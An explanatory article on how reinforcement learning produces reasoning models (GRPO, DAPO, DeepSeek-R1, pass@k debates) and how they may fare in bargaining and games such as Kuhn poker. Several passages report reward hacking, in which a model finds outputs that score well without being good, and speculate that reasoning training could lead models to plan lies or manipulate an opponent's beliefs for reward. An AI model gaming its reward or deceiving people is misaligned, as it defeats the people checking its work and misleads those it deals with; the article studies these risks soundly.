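# Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and how they perform in negotiation, deception and strategic games

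## What reasoning models and strategic games are

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 work the same way. Developers built the method around mathematics, programming and science, where a computer can check the answer and nobody is trying to make the solver fail. Researchers have since had these models haggle over prices, play poker, and join games such as Werewolf, in which a few players with a secret role lie to everyone else. In these settings the other players have their own aims, and whether a move is good can depend on the opponent.

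### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

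A model generates a price offer or a poker bet through this loop, just as it generates any other text. Because of the random draw, the same model in the same position may bid differently on a second try, so a single game is weak evidence of how well it plays. The loop does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anything the model learns about an opponent during a game is therefore stored only in the text of the game so far, and is lost when the conversation ends.

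Jurafsky and Martin divide the training that sets those weights into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make responses like the chosen one more likely. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

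### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering, instead of committing to an answer in its first few words. It helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so an intermediate result can influence everything written after it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares how a model without reasoning and a reasoning model answer a riddle, using responses adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. This explanation comes too late to affect the answer. The reasoning model works through the lines one at a time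 and considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. Around 2022, researchers found that a model would write out its own steps if the prompt included a few worked solutions. Reasoning models do this without the examples because training has made such text more probable. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1, an early reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, which answered without a long chain of thought, solved 12%. The two models differ in both their training and how much they write before answering, so the gap reflects both differences.

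*JudgeRLVR* (2026) divides a reasoning model's output into a long chain of thought, which includes false starts and corrections, and a tidier response that contains the final answer. The text of the chain of thought is called the reasoning trace. The template for the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, instructs the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate pairs of tags, so software can remove the trace before anyone else sees the message. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its full traces. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users, partly for competitive reasons and partly so that its staff could monitor traces that had not been trained to look presentable. In a game, the opponent usually sees the message but not the trace, so the model can reason in private.

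The length of a model's reasoning depends on the problem and ranges from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's current guide for developers. Developers can also adjust the reasoning effort, a setting that runs from "none" to "max" on OpenAI's models, though each model supports only some of the levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, does not support "none". Anthropic likewise offers no way to switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2, where the effort setting controls only its depth. On Anthropic's scale, a model at "low" effort may still skip reasoning on an easy task, while at "max" it always reasons. Experimenters could compare a reasoning model from 2024 with a model that answered at once, but with the newest models they can often compare only more reasoning with less.

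More reasoning also does not guarantee better results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought, and their clearest progress has been in formal domains such as mathematics and logic puzzles, where each step can be verified.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The learner follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the actions are the tokens it may produce next. An episode is one complete run, such as a whole game of chess or one attempt at an arithmetic problem. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more probable.

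The choice of reward strongly affects what a program learns. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the game ends. It warns against rewarding subgoals such as capturing pieces, because the program might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game.

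Reasoning models are trained mostly with verifiable rewards, which come from checks that a computer can run. In a typical problem from Jurafsky and Martin, Herman feeds the birds half a cup of food every morning and half a cup every afternoon, and the model must work out how much he needs for December, January and February. A program can check the answer by comparing the model's last number with the correct total, 90 cups. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for a correct final answer and proper format, with no other requirements for its reasoning.

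An episode of this sort consists of one question and one response, and no opponent reacts to the model. The facts in the question, such as Herman's feeding habits, stay the same while the model works toward 90.

### A haggle over a bicycle

An interaction is strategic when each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own (Pacuit and Roy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). Haggling over a used bicycle is a familiar example. Suppose the buyer will pay at most $50, because above that she would rather take the bus, and the seller will accept no less than $30, because below that he would rather keep the bicycle. These are their private limits, and each knows only their own. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale would. The $20 between the limits is the surplus, the value that a deal creates and that both lose if they fail to agree.

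The seller opens at $55. The buyer offers $25 and falsely says she has only $40 on her. The seller comes down to $45 and invents another caller who wants to see the bicycle that evening. The buyer raises her offer to $35 and says she will leave unless he can go below $40. The seller proposes $38, and the buyer accepts in the sixth message.

At $38, the buyer pays $12 less than her limit and the seller gets $8 more than his, which splits the $20 between them. She got this price largely because of her bluff about the cash. A seller who believes she cannot pay more than $40 sees no point in holding out for $45. Her threat to walk away depends on the same false belief. If she had walked away from a price of $45, she would have given up a $5 gain, so a seller who knew her real limit could have waited for her to come back. A more stubborn seller might have let her go anyway, leaving both with nothing.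 The value of the fourth message depends on who receives it and what that person believes by then, so nobody can grade it by reading it alone, as a program can with "90 cups".

That person's beliefs depend on the earlier messages, so the number of turns, each a single message or move, matters. The opening offers shape what each side expects, every concession reveals something about the limit of the side making it, and a lie told in the second message has to remain believable through the sixth.

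If a reasoning model plays the buyer, its trace can contain the $50 limit, a guess at the seller's limit and the plan to claim $40, while the seller sees only the offer and the claim. The software determines whether the model can still see that plan two turns later. According to OpenAI's guide, its models from before GPT-5.6 by default keep the earlier messages of a conversation but not the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models reuse that reasoning where it is available. Under the older default, the model writing the fourth message can see its own statement about the $40 but not the reasoning that marked it as a bluff. It may still have its true limit, if the instructions state it, and could work out the rest again. Even so, an experiment on long deceptions partly tests the effect of this setting.

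The bicycle example also shows how Sutton and Barto's warning applies to bargaining. If a model playing the buyer gets a reward of 1 for any completed sale, the easiest way to earn it is to pay $50 whenever the seller asks for that much. If the reward is instead the difference between the buyer's limit and the price, the model can earn more by holding out for a lower price, and perhaps also by lying about how much cash it has.

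### Kinds of game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome for each player depends on what the others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds that players can produce an outcome none of them intended, as when a buyer and a seller who both want a sale lose it because they both bluff.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. In a mixed-motive game, such as the bicycle sale, the players have some interests in common and some opposed. The buyer and seller share an interest in reaching a deal, but once they are certain to trade, each extra dollar the seller gets is a dollar the buyer loses. A chess player gains nothing by accommodating an opponent, whereas a buyer who fights for every dollar will sometimes lose a sale that was worth $20 to the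 two of them combined.

A game has imperfect information when some facts that matter are hidden from some of the players. Chess has perfect information because both players see the whole board. The hidden facts are the cards in poker, the roles in Werewolf, and the two price limits in the bicycle sale. Theorists often use a separate term, "incomplete information", for hidden payoffs such as price limits. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* defines complete information as players knowing the rules and one another's payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s that one can treat an unknown payoff as a card that chance deals at the start, so the term "imperfect information" can cover both cases. Hidden facts also make bluffing possible. In the bicycle sale, the buyer could claim to have only $40 because the seller couldn't see how much money she had.

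An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose a buyer and a seller know each other's limits, and each writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Both writing $38 is an equilibrium because a buyer who wrote less would lose the sale, and one who wrote more would pay more. Likewise, a seller who wrote more would lose the sale, and one who wrote less would receive less. Both writing $31 is also an equilibrium, and so is both writing $49. The buyer therefore can't work out which price to write just from knowing what an equilibrium is, and also needs some idea of what this particular seller expects.

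Training on problems like Herman's might help with a sale like this one, because the buyer has to do arithmetic, keep track of offers and check a plan before acting on it, and a long chain of thought is good for all of that. But it might not, since a model can solve any number of such problems without having to guess what somebody else will believe. The first question is therefore whether general reasoning training makes models better at playing over many turns against others. The training may also change how they play. A model that can work out in private what benefits it can plan a lie or a betrayal as well as a fair offer, so it could become a stronger bargainer and a less honest or less cooperative one. If models need practice against an opponent, developers can provide it by training them on the games themselves, with a won game or an agreed price as the reward. The remaining questions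 are whether this works better than more training on mathematics, and whether the skill lasts when the opponent or the game changes.

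## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a model to reason by repeating a short cycle thousands of times. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm updates the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Each problem has a known final answer but no worked solution, so the model has to produce its own reasoning to reach the answer.

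### Checking the answers

R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, went through 10,400 of these steps. In each step, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, giving it 512 answers to learn from. For mathematics questions, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the checking program can find it. For programming questions, software runs the model's code on test cases.

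Mathematics problems need some preparation before a program can check the answers, even when the check is simple. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses about 17,000 problems. Their answers are all whole numbers, because a program can parse a formula incorrectly. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the problem was reworded so that the answer is a + b + c.

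For reasoning problems, DeepSeek scored answers with a fixed rule rather than a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgements. It avoided reward models because a model in training tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it checks only the final answer, so a faulty chain of thought that happens to reach the right number receives the same reward as a sound one.

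### From a score to an update

Write *x* for the problem, *y* for an answer, *θ* for the model's weights, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives that answer. Training tries to maximise the average reward *J*:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward and 𝔼 is an average over problems and over the answers the model would write. The checker is just a program that outputs 0 or 1, so calculus cannot show how to change an answer to make it score better. The policy gradient avoids the difficulty by working on the probabilities of the answers instead:

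$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol ∇_θ denotes the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest, so the second factor is the change that makes answer *y* more probable. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better the answer scored than a baseline. The update moves the weights in that direction if *A* is positive and in the opposite direction if *A* is negative. Using a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so adding the same amount to every reward cannot raise them all.

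The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The same *A* multiplies every term. In a correct answer, an unneeded "so" therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and training can only distinguish the two by averaging over many answers.

### GRPO and a worked example

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from another network that learns to predict the reward. Running that network alongside a large language model is expensive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, takes the baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

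$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training pushes the probability of each correct answer up more strongly than it pushes the probability of each wrong one down, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

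If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight are right, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this removes the learning signal from the problems the model most needs to learn. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 85% of the time.

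The full objective adds two safeguards. In the token-by-token form that *DAPO* gives, it is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

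The sums run over the *G* answers and the |*y*ᵢ| tokens in each answer. The position of a token is *t*, and *y*_{i,<t} are the tokens before it. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current weights, π_θ, divided by its probability under π_old, the weights used to generate the answer. The two sets of weights differ because generating answers is slow, so developers update the weights several times on each batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions, so the weights had already changed fifteen times by the last portion.

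Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, the ratio ρ is capped at 1.2 for a correct answer. A token in one of the two correct answers above starts with ρ = 1 and contributes 1.73. If its probability rises by 20%, it contributes 2.08, and any further rise adds nothing. For a token in a wrong answer, lowering the probability by more than 20% also adds nothing.

The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, a frozen earlier copy of itself. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more, and β sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

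### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Before OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make them follow instructions and match human preferences, according to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026). OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could also produce long and effective reasoning, but did not publish the important details of its method. DeepSeek published a method that worked in 2025.

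DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, one that had only been pretrained. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model began to check its work and try alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

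R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance. The company then trained the model on more examples and ran reinforcement learning again, using reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the rule-based rewards.

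### Corrections to the method

Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may have come from how GRPO calculates its loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to the division by |*y*ᵢ|, the number of tokens in an answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, GRPO divides that penalty among its tokens, so each token gets −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer but −0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. This favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

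Dividing by the standard deviation causes another distortion. With one correct answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples every difference from the mean. With four in eight, it is 0.5, so the differences only double. Questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves therefore gain weight relative to those it solves about half the time. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In the example above, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25.

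Liu and colleagues also found that the base model behind R1-Zero already produced phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that answers with more self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. Longer and more reflective traces are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. This also applies to games, where a long trace about an opponent can look impressive without improving the move.

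*DAPO* shows how much such details can change the result. A first run with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model. The score was low partly because the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. Clipping made this worse. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, so unusual ideas become more common only slowly.

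The ByteDance and Tsinghua team added its fixes one at a time. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised the score to 36%, and raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 brought it to 38%. A gradual penalty for overlong answers then brought it to 41%, and giving every token in a batch equal weight brought it to 42%. Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, taking the score to 50%. It discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both. The contribution of each fix may depend on the order in which the team added them.

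Stability became a greater concern with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change the token's probability. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore computes and clips the ratio ρ for a whole answer instead of for each token.

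Developers in 2026 mostly keep GRPO's comparison within a group and change other parts of the method. Most have dropped the drift penalty, which was originally meant to keep a model near the kind of text on which a learned reward model was reliable. A rule that checks arithmetic does not have that limitation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recent large open systems as having converged on leaving the penalty out. It also reports that the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with nominally the same weights. Mellum2's developers ignore tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much.

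### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more consistently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test based on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

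Training can raise a model's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 60% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

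Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (weights) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Because a model can reach a correct answer by luck in so many attempts, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also reported that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's reasoning traces, did extend what the small model could solve. Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best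 paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later work responds to their test.

Some studies suggest that reinforcement learning partly draws out abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to recover 35%.

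The same experiment also counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view, that training only makes a model's probable outputs more probable. If that were true, sampling more heavily from the base model's probable answers should have a similar effect, but it brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. The few tokens that matter came from the trained model, and no fixed rule that Zhang and colleagues tried could replace them.

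*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then set problems that were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit, and rewarded only correct final symbols. The model began to combine rules, turning, for example, "bae" directly into "a". On the 32 hardest test problems, the model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16. A language model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar change when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

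Abdulsalam and colleagues compared group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with training a model to copy its own successful answers. Copying reinforces any invalid steps in those answers. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it makes steps that appear more often in failures less likely. This helps explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the steps before it.

Other replies concern the test conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found no gain at 128 attempts on familiar kinds of problems, but a consistent gain on harder ones when the training problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes results like those of Yue and colleagues to the usual practice of showing a model worked solutions first, and found that reinforcement learning straight after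 pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. I doubt this explains all of Yue and colleagues' results, since their mathematics models had also skipped the worked solutions.

Cai and colleagues targeted the groups in which every answer is wrong. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 20 worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The teacher's solutions gave the model new information, so the result is equally consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and with the view that reinforcement learning creates ability.

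Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the starting model. If the model already produces full solutions occasionally, training makes them frequent. If it has every component skill but never combines them successfully, there is nothing to reward, and in Qu's experiments on three small models training could then fail completely. A modest number of worked examples of combining the skills was enough to make training work again. If the component skills are missing too, the model needs other training first. This explanation accounts for most of the conflicting results, but nearly all of those results come from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the leading models.

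Reliability may matter more in games than this dispute suggests. A model acting as a buyer sends one message at a time, and no checker picks the best of 256 drafts, so a gain in pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is a gain in play. It is still uncertain whether becoming more reliable at mathematics makes a model more reliable at choosing an offer.

### Episodes with many turns

Developers now use the same method for agents, which are models that act over many turns by searching the web, running code or using other tools. The model writes something, the environment (a search engine, say) replies, the software adds the reply to the text, and the model writes again. Let *a*_t be what the model writes at turn *t*, *e*_t the environment's reply, and *h*_t everything before that turn. The probability of a whole episode τ of *T* turns is

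$$p(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The environment's probabilities, *P*, do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The update changes the probability of the model's own words and treats the replies it receives as fixed. In the simplest version, the model gets a single reward at the end of the interaction, and every turn is assigned the same advantage.

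Suppose the reward in the bicycle sale is the buyer's $12 gain, which is well above the average of her other attempts. Training then makes all three of her messages more likely, even if her threat to leave nearly lost her the sale. It is even harder to work out which message led to the gain when the opponent adapts.

*HybridResearcher* (2026), which trains a research agent, allows up to 100 turns per episode and compares episodes in groups of five for each task. A wrong final answer counts against every search in the episode, including the useful ones. Like *DAPO*, it discards groups whose episodes all succeed or all fail. It also removes a task from the training set after one group in which every episode succeeds, or three in a row in which every episode fails. Some developers add smaller rewards or penalties during the episode. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, penalises episodes with malformed,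 invented or repeated tool calls.

Long episodes also vary widely in length, and expensive hardware sits idle if training waits for the slowest to finish. Many developers therefore keep generating episodes while the weights are changing, so the model learns partly from episodes its earlier versions generated. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the training tokens come on average from five versions back. *Motif 3* (2026) discards samples more than one update old, while *K2-Horizon* caps the correction for old samples at a factor of 2.

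Some evidence suggests that this kind of training does more than make a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. *KARL* (2026) reports that training improved a search agent's best score out of *k* attempts at every *k* tested, including on the kind of question left out of training because the model never solved it. Yue and colleagues had suggested interaction over many turns as a way to overcome the limits they found. But the agent in *KARL* interacted with a search engine, which has no interests of its own, unlike an opponent in a negotiation or game.

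### What a mathematics problem leaves out

In standard reasoning training, the model has no opponent. Systems like the one in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) come closest, with one model both setting programming problems and solving them. The problem-setter gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds less often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds, so the two roles have partly opposed incentives. But once a problem is set, running the program determines the right answer, and the problem-setter doesn't respond to anything the solver writes.

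A negotiation also involves hidden information, unlike a mathematics problem, whose answer follows from the text. More reasoning can help a model find that answer, but it can't reveal the lowest price the bicycle seller will accept. Sometimes the best use of a message is to find out more about that price.

A model also gains nothing by trying to persuade a program that compares two numbers, because the program has no beliefs to change. In the second round of training for R1, however, DeepSeek used reward models to judge some of the answers, and a model could exploit those. DeepSeek found that too many steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The bicycle seller can also be influenced, because he acts on what he believes. If the buyer's reward depends on the seller's decision, the buyer can increase it by changing the seller's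 beliefs, whether with true statements or false ones.

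## What theory predicts about play against an opponent

The bicycle sale allows too many possible messages for anyone to calculate the best one. A poker game with only three cards is small enough to solve exactly, and it still involves bluffing. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published its solution in 1950. Researchers now train language models on the game, including Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *SPIRAL*.

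### Kuhn poker

The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and receives one card, while the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means passing, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. If both check, they show their cards and the higher card wins the other player's ante. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins the other player's two chips.

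Nobody should call with a jack, which can't win, or fold a king, which can't lose. The second player's harder decisions are how often to bluff by betting a jack after a check and how often to call a bet with a queen.

Let *b* be the probability of that bluff, and suppose the first player has checked a queen and now faces a bet. The second player bets every king but only a fraction *b* of jacks, so the chance that this bet is a bluff is *b*/(1 + *b*). Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. The two replies are equally good when

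$$\frac{2b-2}{1+b}=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\tfrac13$$

If the second player bluffs with fewer than one jack in three, the first player should fold every queen, and if the second player bluffs more often, the first player should call with every queen. At exactly one in three, calling and folding give the first player the same average result.

The first player's decision with a jack determines how often the second player should call with a queen. Checking always loses one chip. Betting loses two chips if the second player has a king or calls with a queen, and wins one chip if the second player folds a queen. Betting and checking have the same expected result when the second player calls with a queen one time in three.

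A strategy that randomizes between moves in this way is a mixed strategy. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, proved that the second player has only this one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a whole family. The first player may bluff with a jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, but must then bet kings with probability 3α, check every queen, and call with a queen with probability α + 1/3. With α = 0, the six equally likely deals have these average results:

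| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These add up to −1/3, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, even with perfect play. Kuhn thought this was probably because the first player has to take the initiative.

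### Exploitability

If the second player follows the equilibrium but never bluffs, the first player can fold every queen to a bet and bet every king, winning 1/18 of a chip per hand on average instead of losing 1/18. If the second player instead bluffs with every jack, the first player can check every card and then call bets with queens and kings, winning 1/6 of a chip per hand on average.

A first player who never bluffs can play safely only by also checking every king. If they bet every king instead, each bet reveals the king, and the second player can fold every queen. The first player then loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand against the best reply, twice the unavoidable loss.

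Exploitability measures how much a strategy gives away to an opponent who knows it and replies as well as possible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies π = (π₁, π₂), one for each seat:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

Here *J* is the first player's average winnings. The formula gives the average winnings of a perfect opponent who plays half the hands in each seat, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. If a player follows the equilibrium in the first seat but never bluffs in the second, the result is (1/18 + 1/18)/2 = 1/18. If the player always bluffs in the second seat instead, the result is (1/6 + 1/18)/2 = 1/9.

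Low exploitability is a stricter standard than beating good players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, but a second program trained only to exploit it won 90.5% of games against it. Ratings can miss such weaknesses because they depend on results against particular opponents.

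Mathematics training does not obviously prepare a model for mixed strategies. A model can safely give the same correct answer to a mathematics problem every time, but an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same move with a jack. How often the player makes each move matters only because the opponent may respond to it. At the equilibrium, betting and checking a jack both lose one chip on average, so a model cannot learn from the rewards on those hands how often to do each.

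Reasoning may make a model too predictable. Once a model concludes in its reasoning trace that betting is best, it will almost certainly bet, so any randomness in its play has to come from differences between traces. In ByteDance and Tsinghua's first run with plain GRPO, the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical. In Kuhn poker, a similar loss of variety could lead a model to bluff every time or never, instead of one time in three.

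### Cycles in self-play

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so it always has opponents of matching strength. But plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies without reaching an equilibrium. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of itself, a player earns *s* − *p* on average from rock, because rock beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. In replicator dynamics, a common model of learning, each probability's percentage growth rate equals its move's payoff minus the average payoff, which is zero here. The three growth rates sum to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. At the equilibrium the product is 1/27. A player who starts with rock at 1/2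 and the others at 1/4 has a product of 1/32, so it never reaches the equilibrium. Its play cycles instead, with paper becoming more common first, then scissors, then rock.

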